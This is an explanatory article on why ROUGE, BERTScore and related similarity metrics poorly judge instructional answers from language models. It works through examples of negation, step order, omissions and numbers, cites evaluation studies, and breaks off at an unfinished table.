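# Limits of ROUGE, BERTScore and Similar Metrics for Judging Instructional Answers from Language Models

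## What is an instructional answer, and what does it mean to score it against a reference?

ROUGE and BERTScore are automatic metrics that score machine-written text by its similarity to a reference, a text that people already accept as good. ROUGE counts the words and word sequences that the two texts share. BERTScore uses a language model to represent the words as numbers and compares those representations, so "sofa" and "couch" can count as a near match. Researchers made these metrics for summaries, translations and captions, and have since applied them to answers from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

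Scoring against a reference is an awkward way to judge instructions. People write instructions so that somebody can do something, and the natural test is to follow them and see whether they work. Similarity to another set of instructions is indirect evidence, and only experiments can show how good that evidence is.

About 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations ask for how-to advice, according to *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026), a project that built a large test of how-to procedures. The figure comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study of ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* adds that the study drew on 1.5 million conversations and covered only consumer plans, so it excludes office accounts.

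The 8.5% figure is more than a year old and probably leaves out some requests for instructions, because OpenAI classifies recipes and health and self-care separately, and many people who ask about those want steps to follow. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in a study also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from paid online workers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Practical guidance, a broader category, made up 28.8% of them, but it includes tutoring, so this figure overstates the share of requests for instructions. The number of users has also grown. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than 1 billion, with practical guidance still among the leading uses.

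### Reference, candidate and instructional answer

One example in *How2Everything* has the goal of making spiced nuts with a crisp candy glaze in a Crock Pot, an electric slow cooker. A recipe from the web has eight steps. The cook preheats the pot on high for 15 to 20 minutes, adds nuts, melted butter and powdered sugar, and cooks them with the lid on for 15 minutes. The cook then takes off the lid, turns the heat down to low, and leaves the nuts in for two to three hours with some stirring, adding the spices at the end, before the nuts cool.

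That recipe is the *reference*, a text that evaluators accept as a good answer and compare other answers to. A language model given the same goal writes its own eight steps, and its text is the *candidate*, the answer being evaluated. In its steps, the cook puts everything in the pot, including the spices, cooks on low until the glaze thickens, and cools the nuts on racks.

Both texts are *instructional answers*, which tell someone how to reach a goal, usually as a sequence of steps. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (2025), which sorts the requests that people make of chatbots, has a category for this, with "How do I tie a tie?" as its example. Here the user carries out the task, whereas "Order me a pizza" asks the system to do it, and "How does a car engine work?" doesn't require anyone to do anything afterwards. Acting on the answer also makes mistakes more serious, since a wrong instruction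 for a delicate repair can leave the user with broken equipment.

A candidate and a reference can be compared in two directions. *Precision* is the share of the candidate that also appears in the reference, and *recall* is the share of the reference that also appears in the candidate. For example, one step of the nut recipe, used here as the reference, is "Cover and cook on high for 15 minutes", which has eight words. If the candidate is "Cover and cook until done", which has five, the two share the words "cover", "and" and "cook". Precision is therefore 3/5, or 0.60, and recall is 3/8, or 0.375.

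Most metrics then merge the pair into *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean here is 0.46. It is closer to the lower of its two inputs than an ordinary average is, so a candidate cannot get a high F1 by copying three safe words from a long reference, or by adding words until it has covered every word in the reference. The metrics' full formulas differ in what they count as a match.

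### Correctness and actionability

An instructional answer can fail on *correctness* or *actionability*. It is correct if someone who follows it as written will reach the goal within the goal's stated conditions. It is actionable if the reader can tell exactly what to do, including the quantities, times, tools and order the job needs.

Another pair of texts from Chang and colleagues shows that an answer can be actionable without being correct. The goal is to sell a share in a jointly owned apartment by the required legal procedure. In the reference, the seller has a notary draw up the conditions of sale, sends them to all the co-owners, and waits 30 days in case one of them wants to buy. The share may go to an outsider only after that. The candidate clearly tells the seller to hire a notary, send the notice, keep the postal receipt and sign the transfer. A seller could carry out each of those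 steps this week, but the answer is incorrect because it omits the 30-day wait.

(The goal names no country. Whether 30 days is the right period, or whether any wait applies, depends on where the apartment is, and a person who checks the candidate has only the reference to go by.)

The candidate for the glazed nuts has the opposite problem. Little in it is plainly false, and a cook who has made candied nuts before might do well with it, but a beginner would not know how long to cook them or whether to leave the lid on. The instruction "tighten the bolt to the correct torque" is a clearer example, since it is not wrong but can't be used without knowing the number. The two properties overlap at the extreme, because a sufficiently vague recipe will not produce the dish. Chang and colleagues therefore count severe vagueness, along with missing steps and contradictions, among the flaws that make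 a procedure fail.

Health educators made a similar distinction well before chatbots. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), a checklist for leaflets and videos. AHRQ's *What Is the PEMAT?* defines materials as actionable when people of diverse backgrounds and varying health literacy "can identify what they can do based on the information presented". Under this definition, actionability depends on the reader, so the same leaflet may be actionable for a nurse but not for a patient.

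*The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT) and User's Guide* (Shoemaker, Wolf and Brach, 2013) lists seven items for judging the actionability of printed material, each of which a rater marks "agree" or "disagree". The material should identify at least one action, address the user directly, and break any action into "manageable, explicit steps". The other four items concern aids such as checklists, worked calculations and pictures. This standard is looser than a recipe needs. A leaflet satisfies the first item if it identifies "walk more" as an action, but a cook needs to know the cooking time and heat setting.

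AHRQ says that the PEMAT does not assess accuracy or comprehensiveness, and that a material can be very easy to understand and still contain inaccurate information. The agency also warns that a good score does not guarantee that a leaflet will work, and advises health professionals to try the leaflet on some of their patients.

*SCRIBE* (Fawzi, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) has a more recent rubric, from education. The paper describes training small language models to answer students' questions about feedback on their coursework, such as how to improve a grade. Evaluators marked each answer yes or no on several criteria, including actionability, which meant that the answer offered concrete advice. When 108 students rated answers on a scale of 1 to 5, actionability was worded as "provides clear steps or instructions". Both definitions fit the cook's needs better than the PEMAT's, though neither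 mentions quantities or times.

*SCRIBE* counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the feedback report and with the output of the software tools the model had called, which is a narrower sense of correctness than the one above. An answer could agree with every fact in the report and still recommend a study habit that does nothing for the student's grade. Fawzi and colleagues did not measure whether students' grades improved.

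Their results show that actionability can improve without a similar improvement in correctness. For one of the models, the share of answers to 192 test questions judged actionable rose from about 71% to 85% after training, while the share judged correct went from about 82% to 83%. Across the models, the researchers found no significant change in correctness on these questions. Another language model, GPT-4.1, judged the answers, after the researchers had compared it with two human raters. Measuring actionability alone would have shown a large improvement in the advice, but not whether the advice was any more accurate.

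### Why evaluators use references at all

Some instructions can be tested by carrying them out, without a reference text. A computer program either runs or crashes, and researchers have built simulated households in which software can carry out a plan and check the result. Chang and colleagues call procedures of this kind executable. Most everyday procedures are not executable, which is why a reference text is useful. A language model cannot itself file somebody's taxes or replace a kitchen faucet, and no simulator covers everything people ask about, from selling an apartment to making glazed nuts.

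Having people check the answers instead is more trustworthy, but it is slow and expensive, and it must be repeated for every new model. The test set in *How2Everything* has 7,000 goals, so each model tested produces 7,000 new procedures to read. *How2Everything* collected human judgements on only 200 examples to check its automatic scoring, and in *SCRIBE* two people labelled 60.

References are cheap by comparison, because the web is full of instructions. Chang and colleagues used a pipeline of filters and language-model prompts to extract about 351,000 procedures from 980,000 web pages, at a cost of $5,717, or under two cents per procedure. An evaluator pays for a reference once and can reuse it to score every later model.

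A reference extracted from a web page can be wrong, either because the page is wrong or because the model made a mistake when extracting the steps. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to check whether each reference in the test set would reasonably achieve its goal, and 96.6% passed. If GPT-4.1 is right about the rest, about 240 of the 7,000 references do not work, and a candidate that copied one of them faithfully would be a bad answer.

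The other difficulty is that a reference describes only one way to do a task. There are many good recipes for glazed nuts, for example, and several need an oven. Chang and colleagues reduce this problem by making each goal as specific as possible and telling the model which resources to use and how many steps to write. A person who types a question into a chatbot supplies none of these details, so the range of good answers is wider.

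### What ROUGE and BERTScore were for

Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) in 2004 to evaluate automatic summaries. The emphasis on recall suited that purpose because recall measures how much of a person's summary the machine's summary includes. Tianyi Zhang and colleagues released BERTScore in 2019, named it after BERT, the language model behind the original version, and tested it mainly on machine translation and image captions. BLEU, an older metric that counts shared word sequences and emphasizes precision, also comes from translation.

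In all of these tasks, the candidate and the reference have a common source. Two good translations of a sentence have to carry the same meaning, and two good captions describe the same photograph, so some likeness between them is part of what makes both good. Two good answers about how to unblock a sink address the same problem but may have no steps in common.

According to Chang and colleagues, researchers in earlier studies where models wrote whole procedures still typically scored them with BLEU or similar metrics, or with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text. In some of those studies, the researchers conceded that these scores were a poor guide to whether a procedure was valid, and relied on human raters to judge that.

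### How researchers test a metric

Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings, which they already trust. They collect candidate answers from several models, have people rate them, compute the metric on the same answers, and see how well the scores agree with the ratings.

Human raters disagree with one another, and a metric can hardly be expected to match them more closely than they match each other. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. The two raters in *SCRIBE* reached 0.85, which is high. It also matters what the raters were judging, because a metric that tracks ratings of fluency may not measure correctness at all.

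Agreement between a metric and people can also be measured at two levels. *Item-level agreement* is whether the metric ranks single answers as people do. *System-level agreement* is whether it ranks whole models as people do, based on each model's average score over many questions. An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Three models, A, B and C, each answer three questions. People rate every answer from 1 to 5, and a metric scores it from 0 to 1.

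| | People: A | People: B | People: C | Metric: A | Metric: B | Metric: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Question 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Question 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

On average, both people and the metric rank A first, B second and C third. But if we compare the answers to each question in pairs, the metric gives the higher score to the answer people prefer in only four of the nine pairs, about as many as random guessing would. On question 3, it gives its highest score to the answer that people liked least.

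Researchers often express this as Kendall's tau, the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the number of pairs. In the example, tau is 1 at the system level and (4 − 5)/9, or about −0.11, at the item level. The two values differ because errors on single answers can cancel in an average. With hundreds of questions instead of three, more of the errors can cancel, so a metric that is nearly useless on any one answer may still rank models well. Errors that always favour the same model do not cancel, however many questions there are.

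System-level results also have only one data point per model, so a study with thousands of answers from three models has three data points. Three models can be ranked in only six orders, and a metric that ranked them at random would match the human order one time in six.

The level of agreement that matters depends on how the metric is used. A company that wants to know which model gives better instructions overall needs system-level agreement. Someone who wants to catch a bad recipe or instructions for an illegal apartment sale before a reader acts on them needs the metric to be right about that one answer, which system-level agreement does not ensure.

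## How are ROUGE and BERTScore calculated?

Two short instructions for replacing an electrical switch are enough to work through both metrics.

| | Text |
|---|---|
| Reference | Turn off the power at the breaker. Then remove the old switch. |
| Candidate A | Cut electricity at the panel before taking out the existing switch. |
| Candidate B | Turn on the power at the breaker. Then remove the old switch. |
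| Candidate C | Remove the old switch. Then turn off the power at the breaker. |

Candidate A gives the same instructions as the reference in other words. B changes "off" to "on", and C reverses the two steps. Anyone who follows B or C will be handling a live switch, so only A is safe.

### ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2

Before counting, a ROUGE program typically converts the texts to lowercase and removes punctuation. That leaves 12 words in the reference, 11 in A, and 12 each in B and C.

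ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. A run of n adjacent words is called an n-gram, so one definition, ROUGE-N, covers both:

matches = the sum, over all n-grams, of the smaller of two counts: how often the n-gram occurs in the candidate, and how often in the reference

precision = matches / number of n-grams in the candidate

recall = matches / number of n-grams in the reference

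Taking the smaller count means that a candidate gets no credit for using a word more often than the reference does. "The" occurs three times in the reference and twice in A, so A gets two matches. A candidate that used "the" fifty times would get only three matches.

Lin originally defined ROUGE-N as recall alone. Evaluators now often report F1, which simplifies to:

F1 = 2 × matches / (n-grams in the candidate + n-grams in the reference)

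A shares four words with the reference ("at", "the" twice, and "switch"), so its ROUGE-1 is 2 × 4 / (11 + 12), or 0.348. Three of those four matches are words found in almost any English instruction. B has every word of the reference except "off", so it scores 2 × 11 / (12 + 12), or 0.917. C uses the same 12 words as the reference and scores 1.000, the highest score possible.

ROUGE-2 partly accounts for word order because it compares pairs of adjacent words. The reference has 11 pairs, from "turn off" to "old switch", including "breaker then", because the program removes the full stop between those words. A has ten pairs and shares only "at the" with the reference, so it scores 2 × 1 / 21, or 0.095. B has 11 pairs and shares all of the reference's pairs except "turn off" and "off the", so it scores 2 × 9 / 22, or 0.818.

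C also scores 0.818. Reversing the steps breaks only the two pairs where the sentences met, "breaker then" and "then remove". If the steps were longer, reversing them would lower the score less, since the same two breaks would be a smaller share of the total.

### ROUGE-L

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. The words don't have to be adjacent. A program can find its length by filling in a table, where L(i, j) is the length of the LCS for the first i words of the reference and the first j words of the candidate:

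L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1, if word i of the reference is the same as word j of the candidate

L(i, j) = the larger of L(i − 1, j) and L(i, j − 1), otherwise

The table starts with zeros where i or j is 0, and its last cell holds the length for the full texts. Precision is that length divided by the number of words in the candidate, and recall is the length divided by the number of words in the reference. Lin combined them with an adjustable weight, β:

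F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (recall + β² × precision)

With β = 1 this is the ordinary F1. Larger values of β bring the result closer to recall.

For A, the LCS is "at the the switch", four words long, and the score is again 0.348. B has an LCS of 11 words and scores 0.917. For C, the LCS is "turn off the power at the breaker", seven words. "Remove the old switch" can't be added, because it comes before those words in C and after them in the reference. C therefore scores 7/12, or 0.583.

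| Candidate | Shared words | ROUGE-1 F1 | Shared pairs | ROUGE-2 F1 | LCS length | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct paraphrase) | 4 | 0.348 | 1 | 0.095 | 4 | 0.348 |
| B ("on" for "off") | 11 | 0.917 | 9 | 0.818 | 11 | 0.917 |
| C (steps reversed) | 12 | 1.000 | 9 | 0.818 | 7 | 0.583 |

The only safe candidate has the lowest score on all three metrics.

### Settings that change a ROUGE score

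Two people can compute ROUGE on the same texts and get different scores, partly because they choose different options. One option is stemming, which strips endings such as "-ing" so that "removing" can match "remove". *Python ROUGE Implementation* describes this and other options in a ROUGE program on PyPI, the public index of Python software. The scores above were computed without stemming, but stemming would not have changed them because none of A's verbs is a form of a verb in the reference.

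Lin's original program could also ignore about 600 very common words, an option the Python version lacks. Without "at" and "the", A would share only "switch" with the reference. If the list also contained "on" and "off", as such lists often do, B would become identical to the reference.

ROUGE-L comes in two versions, and the choice matters a great deal for C. The version above treats each text as a single string of words. The summary-level version first splits both texts into sentences. For each reference sentence, it finds the LCS with every candidate sentence and pools the reference words matched in any of them. It then divides the total number of pooled words by the reference's length for recall, and by the candidate's length for precision.

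In C, the second sentence matches all seven words of "Turn off the power at the breaker". The reference's other sentence, "Then remove the old switch", gets four of its words from C's first sentence and "then" from its second. The total is 12 out of 12, so C's score rises from 0.583 to 1.000. The reversal no longer costs it anything, because this version ignores the order of the candidate's sentences. (It still produces one score for the whole text, unlike sentence-by-sentence scoring, which gives each part its own.)

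According to PyPI, the program treats line breaks as sentence boundaries when it calculates summary-level ROUGE-L. Instructions usually have one step per line, so this version would ignore the order of the steps in many texts where order matters most. Evaluators who report only "ROUGE-L" don't specify which version they used.

### BERTScore

Overlap metrics give "electricity" no credit for being close in meaning to "power". *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with the reference sentence "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR, two older metrics, score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

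BERTScore first splits each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An encoder, which is a type of language model, then processes each text and produces a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. The usual encoder for English is RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT. It has 24 layers, and BERTScore takes the vectors from layer 17. Zhang and colleagues chose that layer because its scores agreed best with human ratings of translations from a 2016 competition, while agreement dropped sharply in the final layers.

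The program then compares every token in the reference with every token in the candidate, using cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| × |y|)

Here x · y is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and |x| and |y| are the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and can in principle be as low as −1.

Next, the program matches each token to whichever token in the other text is most similar to it, and averages those best similarities. Averaging over the reference's tokens gives recall, and averaging over the candidate's tokens gives precision:

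recall = (1 / number of reference tokens) × sum over reference tokens x of [max over candidate tokens y of cos(x, y)]

precision = (1 / number of candidate tokens) × sum over candidate tokens y of [max over reference tokens x of cos(x, y)]

F1 combines precision and recall as before. The table below compares "turn off the power" from the reference with "cut electricity" from A. **The similarities are invented** to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

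| Reference token | "cut" | "electricity" | Best match in candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "turn" | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| "off" | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| "the" | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "power" | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Best match in reference | 0.72 | 0.90 | |

Recall is (0.70 + 0.72 + 0.40 + 0.90) / 4, or 0.68. Precision is (0.72 + 0.90) / 2, or 0.81, and F1 is 0.74. The phrases have no words in common, so ROUGE-1 would give them 0.

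This matching is called greedy because each token is paired with its best match, even if that match is already paired with another token. Here, "turn" and "off" both match "cut", which is reasonable because the single verb means the same as the two words together. Greedy matching also means that BERTScore has no equivalent of ROUGE's cap on repeated words. Another metric, MoverScore, instead finds the best matching for the two texts as a whole. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on translations and found that matching the texts as a whole brought no consistent improvement.

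"BERTScore: Evaluating Text Generation with BERT" recommends F1 for general use, but precision and recall can behave quite differently. On a set of shortened texts that people had rated separately for meaning and grammar, recall had a correlation of 0.64 with the meaning ratings, against 0.36 for precision, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. For grammar, precision had the higher correlation, at 0.47 against 0.29 for recall. An evaluator who mainly wants to know whether an answer contains the reference's content therefore has some reason to look at recall on its own.

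If there are several references, the program scores the candidate against each and keeps the highest score. This helps when a task can be done in several ways and each way has a reference.

### Rarity weights

In the basic formulas, "the" counts as much as "power". An optional setting gives more weight to rare tokens, using inverse document frequency (idf):

idf(w) = −log(share of the reference texts that contain w)

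Suppose that there are 1,000 references, and that "the" is in all of them, "turn" and "off" are in 100 each, and "power" is in 10. With natural logarithms, and ignoring a small correction for unseen tokens, the weights are 0 for "the", 2.3 for "turn" and "off", and 4.6 for "power". Weighted recall multiplies each best match by its token's weight and divides the sum by the total weight:

(2.3 × 0.70 + 2.3 × 0.72 + 0 × 0.40 + 4.6 × 0.90) / 9.2 = 0.805

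The poor match for "the" no longer matters, so recall rises from 0.68 to 0.805. Zhang and colleagues found that the weights helped noticeably with image captions but made little or no difference to translations, and left the weights out of most of their experiments. Their software turns the weights off by default, and its documentation, PyPI's *BERTScore*, warns that they become inaccurate when there are few references.

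Weighting words by rarity has a further drawback for instructions, because rarity is a poor guide to a word's importance. "Off" is common and would get a low weight in most collections, even though the safety of the job depends on it.

### Baseline rescaling

Real similarities are bunched much closer to 1 than the invented ones above, and even unrelated sentences get high scores. To make the numbers easier to read, Zhang and colleagues measured what unrelated text scores. For each language and encoder, they paired up random sentences from the web to make a million pairs, and took the average BERTScore as the baseline, b. A score s then becomes:

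rescaled score = (s − b) / (1 − b)

A score equal to the baseline becomes 0, and a perfect score remains 1. In the software's own example, a set of sentences has a raw F1 of 0.9593 and a rescaled F1 of 0.759. Those two figures imply a baseline of about 0.8312:

(0.9593 − 0.8312) / (1 − 0.8312) = 0.759

With that baseline, a raw score of 0.86 is only a little above the score for unrelated sentences. Rescaling shifts and stretches every score in the same way, so it does not change how candidates rank. It also does not make the metric agree better with human ratings.

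Since the baseline depends on the encoder, a BERTScore is hard to interpret without its settings. The software supports about 130 encoders, and its PyPI page recommends a version of DeBERTa over the default because its scores agree better with human ratings. The program prints a code that records the encoder, layer, weighting and software version. According to the documentation, researchers should publish this code with their results.

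### What context adds

BERTScore's encoder computes each token's vector from all the text around it, so "switch" gets different vectors in "remove the old switch" and "switch to a cheaper supplier". Older methods stored one fixed vector for each word, so both uses had the same vector.

Word order affects the score only through the contextual vectors, because the matching step lets a token match any token in the other text. With fixed vectors, and ignoring capitalization, C would score exactly 1, because each of its words has an identical match in the reference. With contextual vectors, "power" in C's second sentence has a slightly different vector from "power" in the reference's first, so the score falls below 1 by an amount that depends on the encoder.

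Zhang and colleagues tested how much this helps, using pairs of questions that people had labelled as paraphrases or not. In an ordinary set, the non-paraphrases were related but different questions. In a harder set, many pairs were made by swapping words, as in "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". The researchers measured how often a paraphrase scored higher than a non-paraphrase, where guessing would give 0.5.

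| Metric | Ordinary pairs | Word-swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.740 | 0.536 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.761 | 0.685 |

ROUGE-L falls almost to chance, while BERTScore keeps most of its advantage. Context clearly helps, but at 0.685, BERTScore still ranks the wrong pair higher nearly a third of the time. The test also used only single questions, so it did not cover changes like the one in C, where each sentence keeps its internal order and only the order of the steps changes.

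### What happens to long answers

ROUGE can be calculated for a text of any length, but BERTScore's encoders have a fixed limit, which for BERT and RoBERTa is 512 tokens. The program adds one marker at the start and one at the end, leaving 510 tokens for the text. According to PyPI, BERTScore is "undefined" beyond this length, and the software truncates longer texts. It keeps only the beginning. The documentation for the latest release, *bert-score 0.3.13*, by Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2023), includes the same warning.

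A text of 510 tokens has roughly 380 English words, and many instructional answers are longer. In an answer with 20 steps of 30 words each, roughly the last seven steps would not affect the score. For example, changing step 18 from "leave the power off" to "turn the power back on before touching the wires" would not change the BERTScore. The program also truncates the reference, so a candidate's score doesn't drop if it omits what the reference includes after the cutoff.

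The input-length limit comes from the encoder, not from BERTScore's formulas, so a different encoder can raise it. PyPI suggests XLNet for longer texts. The newer modern-bert-score package defaults to ModernBERT, an encoder designed for longer inputs, according to its *Source code for modern_bert_score.bert_score*. Lightning AI's *BERT Score* describes another implementation, in which users can control truncation. Readers therefore need to know which encoder and software produced a BERTScore before trusting it for long instructions.

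### BLEU, METEOR and whole-sentence similarity

BLEU multiplies the geometric mean of n-gram precision, for runs of one to four words, by a penalty for candidates shorter than the reference:

BLEU = penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BLEU's brevity penalty is 1 if the candidate is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the candidate. The score is zero if any of the four precisions is zero, so Banerjee and Lavie (2005) warn in *METEOR* that BLEU can be meaningless for a single sentence. Candidate A shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so its BLEU is 0 unless the program applies a correction.

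Their own metric, METEOR, also matches words with the same stem and synonyms, gives recall nine times the weight of precision, and lowers the score by up to half when the matched words are scattered:

METEOR = [10 × precision × recall / (recall + 9 × precision)] × [1 − 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³]

A chunk is a run of matched words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts, and the penalty is smaller when there are fewer chunks.

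Whole-sentence cosine similarity uses one vector for each text instead of one for each token. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) train an encoder on pairs of sentences so that sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors, then usually average the token vectors to get one for the whole text. This makes comparison very fast, but an evaluator can't trace a low score to a particular word, as they can with BERTScore's table of token similarities.

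## Why can a wrong instruction score high and a right one low?

ROUGE and BERTScore measure how much a candidate differs from the reference, and the size of a difference is a poor guide to its consequences. In the power-switch example, changing "off" to "on" cost very little, while a safe rewording lost most of its score. The imbalance grows with length. Suppose that a candidate begins as an exact copy of a 300-word set of instructions and someone then alters it in one of the ways below. If no words match by coincidence, the formulas give these scores:

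| Alteration | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Off" becomes "on" | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.997 |
| "Not" goes into one sentence | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| A ten-word step disappears | 0.983 | 0.980 | 0.983 |
| A dangerous ten-word step appears | 0.984 | 0.980 | 0.984 |
| Two neighbouring ten-word steps change places | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.967 |
| Synonyms replace 30 scattered words | 0.900 | 0.799 | 0.900 |

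Any of the first five changes could ruin the job or injure someone, but the harmless synonyms get the lowest score in every column.

### Every word counts about the same

ROUGE-1 gives every word in the reference the same weight, so an n-word copy with one wrong word scores (n − 1)/n. That is 0.917 for the 12-word switch instructions and 0.997 for a 300-word copy, although the mistake is equally dangerous in both.

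BERTScore also averages over tokens. If "on" and "off" had a similarity of 0.9 (an invented figure) and no other vector changed, replacing one with the other in a 300-token text would lower the score by 0.1/300, or about 0.0003. The real drop would probably be somewhat larger, because the vectors of the surrounding words would change too.

Deutsch and Roth (2021), in *Understanding the Extent to which Content Quality Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, examined which matches make up a score. They used summaries from a 2008 evaluation of summarization systems, in which experts had marked every phrase with the information it expressed. On average, only 25% of a summary's ROUGE-1 score and 15% of its BERTScore came from matches between phrases that expressed the same information. The ROUGE figure is an upper limit, because a repeated word can be paired in several ways and they chose the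 most favourable pairing.

Deutsch and Roth sorted the matches by type. Words that indicate the topic, such as nouns, names and verbs, accounted for 70.6% of the ROUGE score and 57.9% of the BERTScore. Very common words such as "the" accounted for 54.6% and 32.4%, respectively. These groups overlap, since "the" can belong to a noun phrase. Matches of a verb together with its subject or object accounted for only 2.2% and 0.9%, and numerals for 1.5% and 1.7%. They conclude that the scores mostly reflect whether two texts discuss the same topic.

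One of their examples is the reference "Federer beat Nadal yesterday". If a candidate swaps the two names, every word still matches, so ROUGE-1 is 1.000 even though the winner is wrong. ROUGE-1 has the same weakness with instructions. "Add the acid to the water" is standard laboratory advice, while "Add the water to the acid" can make concentrated acid boil and spatter. The two sentences have a ROUGE-1 of 1.000 and a ROUGE-2 of 0.8.

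The exact percentages may not hold for instructions. Recipes contain more numerals than news summaries, and the relations that Deutsch and Roth counted omit some information, such as the nationality in "the Turkish journalist". But a match in topic is probably even less useful for judging instructions, because a current language model asked how to replace a faucet will almost always write about replacing a faucet, whether its answer is good or bad.

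### Numbers and negation

BERTScore can miss a reversed instruction because encoders generally give opposites similar vectors. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this to how encoders learn. They learn to represent a word from the words around it, and opposites tend to appear in the same contexts. For example, "on" and "off" can both follow "turn the power." As a result, "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have similar vectors.

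The metrics do respond somewhat to negation. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) damaged human-written texts in controlled ways and checked whether each metric's average score fell as the damage increased. ROUGE and BERTScore both passed the negation test and most of the others. But any fall in the average counted as a pass, no matter how small, so a metric could pass and still score the negated text higher than a good answer in different words.

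More recent encoders, including some built on large language models, have a similar problem with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. One question was who owned over 15% of a company, and an investor's stake was 20% in one answer and 5% in the other. A model was right if its vector for the question was closer to the correct answer's vector than to the wrong one's.

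Average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models built on large language models averaged 56%, and older encoders averaged 51%. For three-digit whole numbers, which include most oven temperatures in Fahrenheit, the average was 50.6%. The highest accuracy by any model on any number format was 74%, on decimals such as 0.8.

This task is harder than comparing a candidate with a reference, because the model has to represent what "over 15%" means. In another experiment, closer to what a metric does, Deng and colleagues put each whole number from 1 to 1,000 into the same sentence about a shareholding and found that the vectors for neighbouring numbers were almost identical. When the numbers stood alone, their vectors were further apart. The identical surrounding words largely hide the change in the number.

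*TabEmbed* (2026), which introduces an embedding model for tables, includes a similar test with queries such as "Revenue greater than 500". Similarity scores from Qwen3-Embedding, a recent general-purpose model, often had almost no correlation with whether a value met the condition. The paper's own model, trained for tables, did much better, so suitable training can reduce the problem.

There is less recent evidence on negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embedding models failed on a simple example of negation. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), researchers used GTE-large to compare a reference answer with its negation and with a language model's answer. The language model's answer was the most similar to the reference, but the negation was second.

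All these tests of newer models represent a whole text as one vector, so their results apply directly to whole-sentence cosine similarity. They are only indirect evidence about BERTScore, which compares tokens and might preserve more detail about a single number in the text.

### The order of steps

When a candidate answer puts a step in the wrong place, the penalty depends on the step's length, not on whether the order matters. With the whole-text version of ROUGE-L, moving "Turn off the power" from the beginning of a 300-word text to the end lowers the score to 0.987, because four words no longer match in order. Moving a 40-word step about laying out the tools does no harm but lowers the score to 0.867, because 40 words no longer match.

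ROUGE-2 hardly responds to the order of whole steps. He et al. found that it fell only very slightly when they swapped sentences in news summaries. BERTScore passed the same test, but the summaries typically had only three sentences, and a recipe or a repair has many more places where the order can go wrong.

A metric can't handle the order of steps properly unless it represents which steps depend on which. The power has to be off before anyone touches the wires, but a cook can often chop the onions before or after measuring the flour. ROUGE-L uses the same formula to penalize a fatal change of order and a harmless one.

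### Missing steps and added hazards

Omissions and additions of a given size also change the score less in longer texts. If a candidate copies an n-word reference but omits k words, its ROUGE-1 F1 is 2(n − k)/(2n − k). If it copies everything and adds k words, F1 is 2n/(2n + k). Omitting ten words lowers F1 by 0.053 in a 100-word text and by 0.017 in a 300-word text. In the apartment example from *How2Everything*, the missing 30-day wait made the sale unlawful, but the words stating it would be a small part of the text.

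An omission can lower BERTScore even less. The metric matches the reference's tokens for the missing step with the most similar tokens elsewhere in the candidate. For example, "wait 30 days" might partially match a step about posting a notice and keeping the receipt for a month. Precision may also rise, because the candidate no longer contains the text that matched the reference least well.

He and colleagues observed this with summaries of news articles. They cut off the ends of human-written summaries and compared what remained with ten other human summaries of the same article. BERTScore's recall fell, but its precision rose enough to cancel the loss, so F1 did not fall as it should have. The researchers suspect that summaries of the same article resemble each other most at the beginning. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L failed this test too. Every metric passed on single-sentence translations, where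 the two human versions were very similar.

Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025) ran a small test of BERTScore in *Sci2Pol*, which evaluates language models on writing policy briefs. These briefs explain a scientific paper to policymakers. The researchers took a brief by LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct about central banks and climate risk, deleted one section at a time, and computed BERTScore against the published brief after each deletion.

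| What remained | Precision | Recall | F1 |
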